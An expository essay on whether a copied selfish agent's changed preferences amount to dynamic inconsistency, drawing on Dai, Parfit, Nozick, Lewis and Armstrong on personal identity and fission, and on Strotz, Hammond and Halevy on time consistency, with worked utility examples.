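# Do a Copy's Changed Preferences After Forking Count as Dynamic Inconsistency?

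## What happens to a selfish agent's preferences when it is copied?

Thought experiments about copying are common in philosophy and decision theory. A machine scans a person and builds a duplicate, or somebody starts a second instance of a running program, and afterwards there are two agents where there was one. Both remember the earlier life as their own, and both have the earlier agent's character. The event is a fork, and the agents on the far side of it are copies. (The word covers both of them. An agent that wakes up in the original body is a copy too, since it remembers no more of the earlier life than the other one does.)

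Forking poses a particular problem for selfish agents, which care only about what happens to themselves. Few people are entirely selfish, but most are partly so. Before a fork, a selfish agent has some reason to care how both copies will fare, since for all it can tell, it may find itself to be either one. After the fork, each copy cares only about itself. So an agent that wanted its copies to share may become two agents, at least one of which would rather not. This looks like what economists call dynamic inconsistency, where an agent's earlier and later rankings of the same options disagree. But the agent also seems to have wanted the same thing throughout, namely good things for "me".

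An early and clear statement of the case is Wei Dai's 2011 LessWrong post, *Where do selfish values come from?* Dai asked how an agent could be selfish when its brain contains, at birth, no description of the person it is supposed to favour. One reader replied that people look after their own pleasures and pains because those are the only ones they feel. Dai answered that he had already listed that explanation and that it led to problems. When a reader doubted the post's objection, which relied on a thought experiment about a coin toss, Dai offered another that he thought was easier to see.

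An egoist is about to be copied and knows that one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the fork, the egoist would like that copy to choose the 2 units. But the copy is also an egoist, so it chooses the 1 unit for itself. Dai concluded that, before the fork, the egoist would want to turn itself into some other kind of agent.

Dai gave no probabilities, but if the egoist, before copying, gives itself an even chance of being either copy, the generous choice is worth half of 2, or 1, to it, and the grasping choice is worth half of 1, or 0.5. It therefore prefers the generous choice. The copy who actually chooses gets 1 from the grasping choice and 0 from the generous one, so it prefers the grasping choice.

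### A pot of 100 units

In Dai's case, the copy that looks after itself takes something from the other copy and also reduces the total from 2 units to 1. A version in which the total stays the same would separate these two effects.

Suppose an agent is forked into two copies, A and B, and A alone then decides how to divide 100 units of some resource, such as money. A can give each copy 50 units or keep all 100.

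What each agent prefers here depends on how much good a given holding does it, and decision theorists represent that with a utility function, a rule that attaches a number to each thing that might happen, with higher numbers for things the agent likes better. When an agent doesn't know what will happen, the standard theory has it compare expected utilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out, one multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products:

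EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If each agent's utility is the square root of what it holds, then holding nothing is worth 0, holding 50 units is worth about 7.07, and holding 100 is worth 10. The second 50 units add less than 3, far less than the first 50. This is an example of diminishing returns, like a hundred dollars meaning more to someone who has nothing than to someone who is comfortable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts how Daniel Bernoulli developed the idea in the eighteenth century to explain why a gamble with an infinite expected payout in money need not be worth an infinite price. Gabriel Cramer, working on the same puzzle, used the square root.

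Before the fork, the agent again gives itself an even chance of being A or B. If the copies share, it gets 50 units either way, for a utility of 7.07. If A keeps everything, it has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, for an expected utility of 5, so it prefers that they share. After the fork, A knows what each copy will get. Its utility is 7.07 if it shares and 10 if it keeps everything, so it now prefers to keep everything.

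| Who is ranking, and when | A and B get 50 each | A keeps all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent before the fork | 7.07 | 5 |
| Copy A, after the fork | 7.07 | 10 |
| Copy B, after the fork | 7.07 | 0 |

(The absolute size of these numbers means nothing. One could double them all, or add 3 to each, and every agent would have the same preferences as before, much as a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. What matters is which number in a row is larger.)

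The top row relies on an even chance, which one might question because both copies will certainly exist and it isn't clear what the chance is a chance *of*. A contributor to *Are you convinced yet there is something wrong with this whole business*, discussing a different copying scenario of Dai's, thought that what something is worth "to me" after the copying is ill defined beforehand, and suggested programming the agent to add up or average the values to all its descendants. Averaging gives exactly the figures in the table, and adding gives 14.14 against 10, so the earlier agent prefers sharing under all three methods.

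B prefers sharing, as the agent did before the fork. B's margin is wider (7.07 against 0, compared with 7.07 against 5 before), but the order of the two options is the same. If the fork reverses anyone's preference, it reverses A's. A and B come out of the fork with the same memories and character, so forking alone can't explain the reversal. It must depend on where an agent ends up in the arrangement.

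But B is no more committed to the old plan than A is. Suppose there were a third option, in which B gets all 100 units and A gets nothing. The agent before the fork values that at 5, the same as A keeping everything and for the same reason, so it prefers sharing. B values it at 10 and prefers it to sharing. With only the first two options, B's selfish preference happens to match the earlier agent's.

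### When the ranking turns round, and when it doesn't

The agent's preference for sharing before the fork depends on the square-root utility function. With a linear utility function, each unit is worth as much as the last, so 50 units are worth 50 and 100 are worth 100. Sharing equally is then worth 50 to the agent before the fork, but so is A keeping everything, since that gives the agent half a chance of 100. Every other division is worth 50 too. If A gets x units and B gets the rest, the expected utility is half of x plus half of 100 − x, and the x cancels out. The agent therefore has no preference before the fork about how its copies split the pot, while A wants all of it afterward. This is a change of some sort, but it doesn't reverse an earlier preference for sharing, because there wasn't one.

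A real reversal requires the earlier agent to have a reason to favour sharing. Diminishing returns are one such reason, and another is that sharing increases the total. For example, if utility is linear and two cooperating copies can turn the 100 units into 120 and take 60 each, the agent before the fork values sharing at 60 and A keeping everything at 50. After the fork, A compares 60 with 100 and keeps everything. The earlier agent and A disagree whenever sharing gives each copy between 50 and 100 units. Above 100, A would also prefer to share, for purely selfish reasons.

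Dai's case is of this second kind. He states the payoffs in units of pleasure, which already account for any diminishing returns from money or food. The earlier egoist therefore prefers the generous choice simply because 2 units are more than 1.

Suppose instead that returns increase, so that utility rises with the square of the holding, perhaps because a large stake creates opportunities that two half-stakes don't. Before the fork, sharing is worth 2,500 to the agent and A keeping everything is worth 5,000, so the agent prefers to gamble on being the copy who gets everything. After the fork, A still prefers this, but B, the copy without the pot, reverses its ranking because sharing would give it 2,500 instead of nothing.

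### Outcomes, standpoints and the word "I"

The table's columns and rows represent different kinds of things, and the dispute over how to describe A's change is largely about whether a preference belongs to a column or a row.

The columns are outcomes. An outcome is a full description of who gets what, by name, such as "A has 100 units and B has none". It leaves out which person is "me". Decision theorists often use the word more loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them count any facts about the decision-maker's situation that matter to her, so "I have 100 units" could also be an outcome in their sense. The rows are standpoints. A standpoint is a particular agent at a particular time, ranking the outcomes. Philosophers call the combination of an outcome and a standpoint a centred world, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs*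 (2022) describes as a triple of a world, a time and an individual. The usual picture is a map with an arrow marking "you are here". The outcome is the map, and one can know the whole map without knowing where the arrow goes.

Words like "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, which means that what they refer to depends on who uses them, and where and when. An indexical preference is one that its owner would state with such a word, so what satisfies it depends on who has it. Selfish preferences seem to be the clearest examples. A commenter on Dai's post compared indexical preferences to a file offset, a number that tells a computer how far into its stored data to look. A copy of the number on another machine is identical but leads to different data.

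Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show how preferences about oneself can differ from preferences about outcomes. In one, one person wants to lead and another wants to follow. They clearly want different things and behave accordingly, yet they favour exactly the same outcome, in which the first leads and the second follows. In the other example, the philosopher David Hume and Heimson, a deluded man who believes that he is Hume, could both want to have written Hume's *Treatise*. There is a good sense in which they want the same thing, but only Hume has it.

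The copies are in something like the second position. Each could say "I want the 100 units" and mean it equally, but no outcome gives both of them what they want.

### Two descriptions of A's change

One could say that A's preference reversed. Before the fork, the agent ranked "50 each" above "A has 100, B has none". After the fork, A, who is continuous with that agent in memory and character, ranks them the other way round. The outcomes specify by name who gets what, so the options are the same before and after the fork.

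Dai's 2011 post includes a design for a selfish agent that fits this description closely. The agent starts out caring about everyone, but each time it observes something, its utility function changes and it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. In the example, the agent cares about both future copies before the fork and adds up their utilities, which gives 14.14 for sharing against 10. Then A sees that it is A, which B doesn't see, so B drops out of A's utility function and the comparison becomes 7.07 against 10. In this design the values themselves change when A finds out who it is.

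People who think this way often compare the conflict to ordinary failures of resolve. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Wei Dai, 2023) lists indexical values of this kind among the unsolved problems of decision theory. One reply called the conflict a value disagreement between copies and likened it to hyperbolic discounting, in which a person prefers a larger, later reward while both rewards are far off, but prefers the smaller, sooner one once it is close. In hyperbolic discounting, the disagreement is between one person's selves at different times, whereas after a fork it is between copies who exist at the same time.

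On the other description, A's preference has not changed. The agent wanted resources for itself before the fork, and A still does. Only the reference of "I" in "I want the resources" has changed. Before the fork, "I" referred, uncertainly, to both future copies, and now it refers to A.

Dai describes a selfish agent whose utility function never changes and depends only on what the agent perceives. His example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that tries to maximise the reward it receives through its own inputs. When such an agent is forked, both copies have the same utility function, but they come into conflict because they receive different inputs.

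*Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility* (Skalse, 2018) describes a closely related case, in which two copies of a program with the goal of gaining resources share an environment and each pushes it towards a different state. Skalse treated a utility function as a rule that assigns numbers to states of the world, so he counted the copies as having different utility functions despite their identical code. Two commenters responded without disputing what the copies would do. Robert Miles pointed out that a goal containing the word "me" doesn't assign numbers to states of the world until somebody specifies which agent "me" refers to. The other commenter imagined cloned people fighting over dollars because each wants them in a different wallet.

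On both descriptions of the fork, the earlier agent hopes that A will share, and A keeps the pot, so no one can tell by watching A which description is right.

A third design in Dai's post can avoid the conflict. Its utility function is fixed and contains a detailed description of the person it favours, written when the agent is created. If that description fits both copies equally well, A cares about B as much as about itself and shares the pot as the earlier agent wanted. Dai thought humans couldn't start out with this design, since nobody is born with such a description in their head, though he allowed that people might have since turned themselves into something like it. He left open what a selfish person ought to do. In a March 2024 comment on *in defense of anthropically updating edt*, he wrote that he was still in essentially the same position.

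## What does a selfish agent want before it is copied?

The agent in the running example wants its copies to share because it cares about both of them. But a selfish agent cares only about what happens to itself, and it isn't obvious that both copies count as itself, or that either does. If only A counts, the agent has no reason to want A to give away half the pot, so A wouldn't be going back on an earlier preference by keeping it all.

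So the puzzle depends on how a selfish agent extends its concern for itself to two successors. People have proposed several rules for this.

### Averaging and adding

In the running example, the agent wants its copies to share the pot. This is true whether it averages their welfare, adds it up, or expects to be each copy with an even chance. A is the copy who later reverses this preference. There will be two copies whatever A does, so their total welfare is always twice the average, and adding and averaging rank every division of the pot the same way.

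An agent that averages its copies' utilities and one that adds them do disagree when the number of copies is open. Suppose the agent may fork into as many copies as it likes, and the copies will split the 100 units equally. With n copies, each gets 100/n units and a utility of 10/√n, so the average utility is 10/√n and the total is 10√n. An agent that averages would rather not fork, since its average is 10 if it stays single and 7.07 with two copies. An agent that adds always prefers more copies, since its total rises to 20 with four copies at 25 units each and to 100 with a hundred copies at one unit each.

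That seems a strange thing for a selfish agent to want, but averaging also leads to strange choices. In *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, Noonan (2023) discusses Jacob Ross's case of a man whose life has contained nothing but pain and who must choose between two operations. The first leaves one person, who is tortured for ten years. The second leaves two people, and a coin toss decides which of them is tortured for ten years and which for nine. The average is 9.5 years, so an agent that averages has a reason to choose the second operation. An agent that adds gets a total of 19 years for the second operation, so it chooses the first.

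The same disagreement came up in the comments on a 2014 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong about selfishness and copying. One commenter objected that an agent that averages over the people it might be could offer one price for a bet while knowing that it would offer a higher price once it learned who it was, whoever that turned out to be. Armstrong replied that this agent was mixing two rules, averaging over people within each possible world but ignoring the worlds in which it didn't exist. He doubted that any utility function over worlds could do both.

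Armstrong also gave an example where he thought averaging made sense. A mind running on computers is about to eat a simulated chocolate bar and then stub its toe. The number of computers running it varies from moment to moment, but they all do the same thing, so the mind will never notice the changes. Should it pay for more computers while it eats the chocolate and fewer when it stubs its toe? The commenter thought it should if the copies differed from one another, and found the question harder if they didn't.

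Nobody has settled whether a selfish agent about to be copied cares about the sum or the average of what its copies get. The pot example doesn't require an answer because, as Armstrong said, the difference between adding and averaging only shows up when we compare worlds with different numbers of people.

Another of the commenter's distinctions matters more here. An agent might add up the welfare of everyone it could turn out to be, then stop counting a copy once it learns that it is the other one. Dai's design for an agent whose values change when it learns who it is works this way. Or an agent might value its copies themselves, in which case learning who it is changes nothing and A still shares the pot. The puzzle arises only if the agent cares about both copies before the fork and only one afterward.

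### Following one copy

Many people would say that whoever wakes up in the original body is the original, and that the other copy is a newcomer with somebody else's memories. A selfish agent that thinks this way cares only about the copy that will have its body.

If A has the original body, the agent values sharing at 7.07 and A keeping everything at 10, so it wants A to keep everything, and A does. An original that controls the pot therefore never reverses its preference. B's ranking now differs from the earlier agent's, because B would rather have half. If B has the original body instead, the agent values sharing at 7.07 and A keeping everything at 0, so it prefers sharing, though it would like B to get everything even more. A, in its new body, keeps the pot. A remembers wanting to share, but by the agent's own rule, that was another person's wish. So nobody has changed their mind in either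 case.

A fork needn't leave an original body behind, which is a problem for this rule. A machine could destroy the old body while building two new ones, and a program that someone starts twice never had a body in the relevant sense.

Robert Nozick's closest continuer view covers more cases. As Cooper (2008) explains it in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, a later thing is the same thing as an earlier one if it continues the earlier one more closely than anything else does, and closeness is a weighted mix of several dimensions. The standard example is the Ship of Theseus. Sailors replace its planks one at a time at sea, and someone on shore builds a ship from the old planks. The ship at sea is closer to the original in structure, and the ship on shore is closer in material. If the two dimensions count equally, there is no closest continuer and neither ship is the original. Nozick thinks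 people, unlike ships, partly choose how much each dimension counts in their own case.

An agent that puts nearly all the weight on its body will therefore want what it would want under the original-body rule. An agent that puts the weight on memory and character may find that A and B are tied, in which case it is, strictly speaking, neither of them. *The Closest Continuer View Revisited* (Slors, 2004) points out that Nozick's theory allows a human being to divide but not a person. Nozick didn't think a tie was as bad as death. Cooper reports his idea that a person could view the two branches through "Platonic glasses", seeing each as the nearest available thing to his own continued life, and care about each as he cares about himself. The agent then cares about both copies again, so it wants them to share, and A reverses that preference after the fork.

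This makes the agent's wishes very sensitive to small differences in closeness. If A is even slightly closer than B, the agent wants A to have everything, but if they are tied, it wants them to share. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, objected to a similar jump in Nozick's theory. Nozick held that we would care just as much about our closest continuer however close it was, provided it was close enough. Parfit asked why replacing a few cells, or gaining one new desire, should reduce full concern to much less. He then partly withdrew the objection because it might suit Nozick to care about himself as if the facts were more clear-cut than they are.

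Letting concern come in degrees could avoid the jump. Suppose the agent weights A's welfare by w and B's by 1 − w. Sharing is worth 7.07 whatever w is, because both copies get the same. If A keeps everything, the outcome is worth 10w. The agent therefore wants A to keep everything only if w is above 0.707, which means caring about A roughly two and a half times as much as about B. A slight preference for one's own body, or for the copy who will remember a little more, isn't enough to make the agent want this.

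### Counting neither copy

Some people think that they would survive if a machine made one copy of them and destroyed the original, but that they would cease to exist if it made two, because one person can't be two people and neither copy has a better claim to be the original. A selfish agent that takes this view gives no weight to either copy. It therefore has no preference about the pot before it is copied, so the copies' later preferences don't reverse an earlier one.

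| Whom the earlier agent cares about | A and B get 50 each | A keeps all 100 | Copy that ranks them the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, averaged | 7.07 | 5 | A |
| Both, added | 14.14 | 10 | A |
| Only A (as closest continuer or original body) | 7.07 | 10 | B |
| Only B (as closest continuer or original body) | 7.07 | 0 | A |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No reversal |

The last column is blank only once because A wants the whole pot and B wants half of it, so an earlier agent that prefers either option must disagree with one of the copies. Changing the rule can only move the disagreement from one copy to the other, but the change can affect whether the copy that disagrees counts as the earlier agent.

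The agent that cares about neither copy is consistent, but its preferences are hard to accept. It would give up almost anything to stop the second copy from waking. If somebody offered to destroy B before it woke and leave A with a single unit, the agent would value that at 1, and would value two copies with 50 units each at 0. It would also see a fork as a way to escape future suffering. Noonan describes someone who knows that whoever comes out of an operation will face terrible torture. If he cares only about his own future, and thinks that dividing would end his existence, he should ask the surgeon to make two people instead of one, but it is hard to believe that he would gain anything by it.

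Parfit argued that this way of thinking about division is wrong. In his main example, a surgeon divides Parfit's brain and transplants one half into each of his two brothers' bodies. Both patients wake up with Parfit's memories and character. People have lived on with half their brains destroyed, so Parfit would survive if only one transplant worked. He asked how it could then count as a failure if both worked.

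Division does seem to be a kind of failure to survive, because the other descriptions are worse. The original person can't be only one of the two patients, since neither has a better claim to be him. He can't easily be both, since they could live far apart and one day play tennis as strangers. Parfit concluded that the best description is that neither patient is the original person, but he thought this hardly mattered. He compared someone who dreads division to someone who learns of a drug that would double his remaining years and treats taking it as death. The only difference is that in division the extra years run at the same time.

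Parfit split personal identity into two parts. The first, which he called R, is continuity of memory, intention, character and the like, with the right kind of cause. The second, U, is uniqueness, meaning that R holds towards only one future person. When both transplants work, U is missing, but the original person's relation to each patient is in itself the same as if the other transplant had failed. Parfit claimed that what matters most about a relation must lie in the relation itself, so R keeps nearly all of its value without U.

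Someone could reject this step by insisting that uniqueness matters a great deal. But then a patient in one wing of the hospital would have to care enormously about what had happened in the other wing, and few people would accept that about their own survival. Parfit did allow uniqueness to make a small difference. Living alongside one's double might be uncanny, and two people who both want to write the same book would get in each other's way. But a man who wants to be both a novelist and a philosopher might prefer dividing to ordinary survival.

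If Parfit is right, the agent about to fork has good reason to care about both A and B, which is enough to raise the puzzle. His argument doesn't establish how to combine these two concerns, though. His example of a drug that doubles one's years suggests adding them, but an agent that simply added them would think division twice as good as ordinary survival, and Parfit called it about as good.

He also undercut one argument for averaging the copies' welfare. He held that "Shall I be this one or that one?" is an empty question once one knows that each patient will have half of the brain and all of the memories. On his view, there is no further fact to which the agent could assign an even chance. An agent who accepted this could still average its copies' welfare, but it would be weighing two people's interests rather than forming an expectation about which of them it will be.

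On Parfit's description, the earlier preference for sharing belonged to a third person, who no longer exists. A inherited it, much as A inherited the memories. Parfit said that someone about to divide could "quasi-intend" one successor to travel the world and the other to stay at home, and that both would wake with these intentions and carry them out unless they changed their minds. He saw that this could go wrong if he were torn between an unpleasant duty and a seductive desire, and assigned the duty to one successor and the desire to the other. The successor with the duty would be just as torn, and might well ask why it should have to be him. A is in the same position, with 100 units in hand and an inherited intention to give half of them away.

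### Two people all along

In "Survival and Identity", David Lewis wanted to agree with Parfit that R is what matters while keeping the ordinary belief that identity is what matters. His solution was to say that A and B both existed from the start, so nobody begins or ceases to exist in a fork.

This relies on a view of people as made up of short-lived stages that follow one another in time. A and B share all their stages up to the fork and none after it, as two roads can share a stretch and then part. On this view, what looked like one agent before the fork was already two people sharing one body and one mind.

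Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, complained that this was like saying that East and West Germany had been different nations even before 1945. His more serious objection concerned a case in which A dies soon after the fork and B lives for decades. A's earlier stage has the R relation to B's later life, so if R is what matters, A has what matters in survival. But Parfit said that B, who survives, is the wrong person.

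In reply, Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, asked what A could have wanted before the fork. Every thought the shared stage had belonged to both A and B. It couldn't want one thing on behalf of A and another on behalf of B, so A couldn't have had the plain desire that he himself survive. If he knew about the fork, the closest he could come was a plural desire, either weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive"). Lewis thought the weak desire was the important one. B's survival satisfies it, and it was A's desire as much as B's.

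As evidence, he borrowed an insurance scheme from a novel. A company records your mind from time to time and, if you have a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into a new body. The person who has the accident still dies. If you would be fairly content with the scheme anyway, your desire to survive is mainly the weak one.

Lewis's account makes it harder to claim that A wanted the same thing throughout. Noonan, who defends a similar view, says that before the operation there is no single chooser and each person can only think "we", while afterwards each can think "I". So on this view A did have the earlier preference, which Parfit would deny, but it wasn't about "me". Lewis held that even if nobody knew a fork was coming, a wish for "me" to survive would rest on the false assumption that only one person was there to have it.

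It is less clear what "we" want done with the pot. Lewis was writing about survival, which a person either has or lacks. If the weak desire, applied to money, is "let at least one of us have 100 units", then A keeping everything satisfies it and sharing doesn't, so B is the one who reverses. A strong desire that all of us have something favours sharing, so A is the one who reverses. But money comes in amounts, and two people sharing a mind could equally well want the largest total or the best average, so knowing that the earlier preference belonged to both copies isn't enough to determine what it was.

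### Does ordinary selfishness pick a rule?

In a 2014 post, Armstrong suggested that ordinary selfishness doesn't determine what an agent wants before it is copied. Roughly, he described an ordinarily selfish person as someone who expects his future selves to form a single, slowly changing line, and who values the happiness of all of them and of nobody else. This description works well enough for every life so far, but Armstrong pointed out that it is only part of a utility function, because it covers only the worlds in which nobody forks. One can fill in the rest in many ways, all of which agree with ordinary selfishness when nobody forks. He thought it pointless to argue about which one was really selfish.

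He treated theories of personal identity in the same way. Each theory corresponds to a set of values, in which you care about a future person if and only if the theory counts that person as you. Even the view that a person who forks has ceased to exist, which he found mildly ridiculous, corresponds to clear preferences.

Talking about values helps partly because they don't have to obey the logic of identity. If the earlier agent is identical to both copy A and copy B, then A is B, which is absurd. But the earlier agent can care about both copies even if A doesn't care about B at all. In a similar example from Armstrong, which involves one life instead of two copies, a young student values the old woman she will become, but the old woman doesn't value the student. He called this inelegant but not ridiculous.

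A commenter objected to the inference that, because everyday cases don't settle the question, there is nothing to settle. Two early humans might agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds, then meet a penguin and argue about whether it is one. Their earlier agreement doesn't settle whether a penguin is a bird, but there might still be a best answer.

The objection seems right that everyday selfishness is compatible with all of these rules, but that doesn't make them equally good. Parfit's comparison of one successful transplant with two is a reason to think at least one of them is bad. Choosing among the others would take further argument.

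Armstrong offered a way to rank kinds of selfishness, though he had said it was pointless to ask which was correct. He considered an agent that values all its own future selves but no other copies, and that chooses each act for its effects. Before a fork, this agent would want its copies to value each other equally, because that gives it the best prospects. After the fork, the copies are rivals, which probably hurts both. The agent therefore does badly by its own standards, and Armstrong called this kind of selfishness inferior. The agent would do better with a utility function that valued all copies equally, or with a way to hold its copies to the earlier plan.

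This counts against an agent only if it cares about its copies. Someone who regarded all his future selves as strangers would soon die, as Armstrong observed, and wouldn't see that as a problem.

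## What do economists and decision theorists mean by dynamic inconsistency?

The criteria that economists and decision theorists use for dynamic inconsistency come mostly from cases in which one person's wishes at a later date conflict with their earlier ones. For example, a man may decide on Monday to start saving on Friday, then find on Friday that he would rather spend the money.

Much of this work goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over some period and picks the plan that looks best today. He concluded that the person generally wouldn't stick to the plan if he could reconsider it later, even if his means and desires turned out exactly as he had expected.

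Strotz traced dynamic inconsistency to the way people discount the future, which means giving less weight to a benefit because it comes later. The weight a person gives to drinking champagne next September 26 might depend on the date itself, because it is his birthday, or on how far away it is. The weight can change as the date approaches only if it depends on how far away the date is.

Strotz treated time as continuous, but the idea is easier to see in weeks. In week τ, the person values a plan at

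V = λ(0)u(c₀) + λ(1)u(c₁) + λ(2)u(c₂) + …

where c₀ is what he consumes that week, c₁ is what he consumes a week later, and so on. The function u measures how much good this does him at the time, and λ, the discount function, gives the weight for each distance from the present. Next week he will use the same λ, but every date will be one week closer.

### The same rule in week 0 and week 4

Suppose a man values money he can have now at its full amount, and money he has to wait for at four-fifths of its amount, however long the wait. In week 0, he compares $100 in week 4 with $110 in week 5. He has to wait for both, so he values them at $80 and $88 and prefers the $110. In week 4, he can have the $100 now, so he values it at $100. He still has to wait for the $110 and values it at $88, so he prefers the $100.

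| When he compares them | $100 in week 4 | $110 in week 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 80 | 88 |
| Week 4 | 100 | 88 |

This is present bias. The hyperbolic discounting that one of Dai's readers mentioned is a form of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save is near, prefers one more small indulgence.

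The man in the table has followed the same rule throughout. He would state it in terms of "now" and "later", using the same words in week 0 and week 4, but "now" would refer to a different week each time. Strotz described the change in much the same way. He thought a man could reasonably drop yesterday's plan, even with no unexpected change in his tastes and no new information, because his discount function had moved forward in time with him.

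Some discount functions avoid this problem. If a woman discounts rewards by 5% per week of delay, the two rewards are worth about 81 and 85 to her in week 0, and 100 and 104.5 in week 4. The later reward is worth 4.5% more in both weeks. Strotz proved that only discount functions of this kind, with λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, guarantee that a person will always confirm their earlier plans. In week 0, the weight of week 5 relative to week 4 is λ(5)/λ(4). In week 4, it is λ(1)/λ(0). If these ratios differ, her preference between some pair of rewards will reverse between the two weeks. To prevent this for every pair of dates, the weight must fall by the same proportion with each additional week of delay.

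### The outcome test and the plan test

The simplest criterion of dynamic consistency compares an agent's rankings of the same outcomes at two times. Write x ≽ₜ y for "at time t, the agent likes x at least as much as y". The agent passes the outcome test if, for all outcomes x and y and any two times s and t,

x ≽ₛ y if and only if x ≽ₜ y.

The present-biased man fails this test because he ranks "$100 in week 4" and "$110 in week 5" differently in week 0 than in week 4, even though the outcomes are the same. He used the same rule both times, but the test compares rankings, not rules. By this standard, an agent can be dynamically inconsistent while following a fixed indexical rule. The word whose reference shifts is "now" in his rule and "I" after a fork.

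A different criterion looks at plans. Decision theorists draw a series of choices as a tree, which branches wherever the agent has to choose or chance intervenes. A plan specifies a choice for every point where the agent might have one. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, supposed that an agent may plan again at each point, considering only the part of the tree that remains. Let P(T) be the set of plans that the agent adopts at the start of tree T, and let P(Tₙ) be the set that it adopts on reaching point n, for the remaining tree Tₙ. The agent's planning is dynamically consistent if, at every point n,

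P(Tₙ) = the plans in P(T), with everything outside Tₙ left out.

Under Hammond's condition, an agent that plans afresh at any point in the tree, even one its original plan would avoid, arrives at the same plans for the rest of the tree as it had at the start. The plan test is more lenient and requires only that the plan the agent judged best beforehand still be best, in its judgement, at each later point the plan reaches.

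An agent can abandon a plan without changing how she ranks her options. Suppose a woman has a 25% chance of getting to choose between $300 for sure and an 80% chance of $400. At the start, planning to take the sure money gives her a 25% chance of $300, and planning to gamble gives her a 20% chance of $400. The two chances seem close, so she plans to gamble. But she likes certainty, so if she does get the choice, she takes the sure $300. She has abandoned her plan, but none of her rankings has changed, since she would also have chosen $300 for sure over an 80% chance of $400 if offered that choice at the start.

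Someone who maximises expected utility can't reverse his preference in this way. If u(0) is 0, he compares 0.25u(300) with 0.2u(400) at the start. If he later gets the choice, he compares u(300) with 0.8u(400). Both values are four times what they were, so he ranks the options the same way.

Hammond used facts like this to argue for expected utility. He assumed that an agent who reaches a point in a tree in effect faces a new tree that starts there. He then showed that if we can explain an agent's behaviour in every finite tree as avoiding consequences it could have predicted it would regret, its preferences must satisfy certain conditions. The woman who likes certainty violates one of these, the independence axiom, which requires an agent that prefers one gamble to another to keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions.

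Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended people like her. He argued that a risk they ran may still matter to them even if it did not materialize. When the woman gets her choice, she can remember that she had a three-in-four chance of not getting it, and judge her options as parts of the whole gamble. She then prefers the 80% chance of $400, as she did at the start, and carries out her plan. So she fails the plan test only if she ignores how she got there. Hammond ruled out this use of memory by supposing that each point starts a new tree.

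An agent can also fail the outcome test without abandoning a plan. Suppose the present-biased man signs a contract in week 0 that pays him $110 in week 5 and can't be cancelled. In week 4 his ranking reverses and he wishes he could have the $100 instead, but the contract prevents him from switching.

Strotz called this strategy precommitment and used it himself by having his university pay his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant forgoing interest. His other strategy, consistent planning, was for people who can't bind themselves. They choose the best plan among those they expect to follow. If the present-biased man plans this way, he predicts in week 0 that he will take the $100 and makes no plans that depend on waiting for the $110. His behavior then matches his expectations, but he still ranks the two rewards differently in week 0 and week 4.

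Decision theorists often call an agent sophisticated if he foresees his own changes of mind and naive if he doesn't. Hammond compared the two in a 1976 paper, whose abstract appears in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*. He found that, under special assumptions, naive and sophisticated choices fit a single preference relation only if they coincide, which they do when the agent's tastes are "essentially consistent". Foreseeing a change of mind therefore doesn't remove the conflict between earlier and later preferences.

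### Changing one's mind because of news

People often change their choices because they learn something, and neither test counts this as dynamic inconsistency. Suppose a woman assigns a utility of 10 to going without an umbrella on a dry day, 8 to carrying one on a dry day, 6 to carrying one in the rain, and 0 to getting soaked. The night before a walk, she puts the chance of rain at 10%. If she had to decide then, she would leave the umbrella at home, since the expected utility of doing so is 9, compared with 7.8 for taking it. In the morning she sees that it is raining and takes the umbrella.

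Her choice has changed, but she still ranks the four outcomes as she did the night before, so she passes the outcome test. Taking the umbrella isn't an outcome, because its result depends on the weather.

She also passes the plan test. If she can wait until morning to decide, her best plan the night before is to take the umbrella only if it is raining, which has an expected utility of 9.6. When she picks up the umbrella in the rain, she is carrying out that plan.

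The present-biased man can't explain his change of mind this way. In week 0, he already knew that week 4 would come and what each reward would be, and he still wanted his later self to wait. (Whether a copy that finds out it is A has learned something like the weather, or something more like the date, is harder to decide.)

### Halevy's three properties

Choices like the present-biased man's involve both the date when the person compares the payments and the date of each payment. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defined three properties of preferences by moving one or both of these dates.

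Write (x, t) for a payment of x dollars at time t, and ∼ₜ for indifference at time t, meaning that the person likes two payments equally when he compares them then. Let a and b be two delays. For all times t and t′, the statement

(x, t + a) ∼ₜ (y, t + b)

holds if and only if

- **Stationarity:** (x, t′ + a) ∼ₜ (y, t′ + b)
- **Time invariance:** (x, t′ + a) ∼ₜ′ (y, t′ + b)
- **Time consistency:** (x, t + a) ∼ₜ′ (y, t + b)

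A person's preferences are stationary if delaying two payments by the same amount doesn't change which one the person prefers today. Someone with stationary preferences who would wait a week for an extra $10 today would also plan today to wait that extra week if both payments were a year later. Preferences are time consistent if the person still prefers the same payment when comparing the two at a later date, with the payment dates unchanged. This is the outcome test applied to dated payments. Preferences are time invariant if the choice stays the same when the payments and the date of comparison all move by the same amount. Someone with time-invariant preferences who would wait a week for an extra $10 today would make the same choice if offered it a year from now.

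Any two of these properties imply the third. Moving the payments and the date of comparison together is the same as moving the payments and then the date, so if two of these three moves leave a person's preferences unchanged, the third must too. Halevy's proof has two steps for each pair of properties, starting each time from (x, t + a) ∼ₜ (y, t + b).

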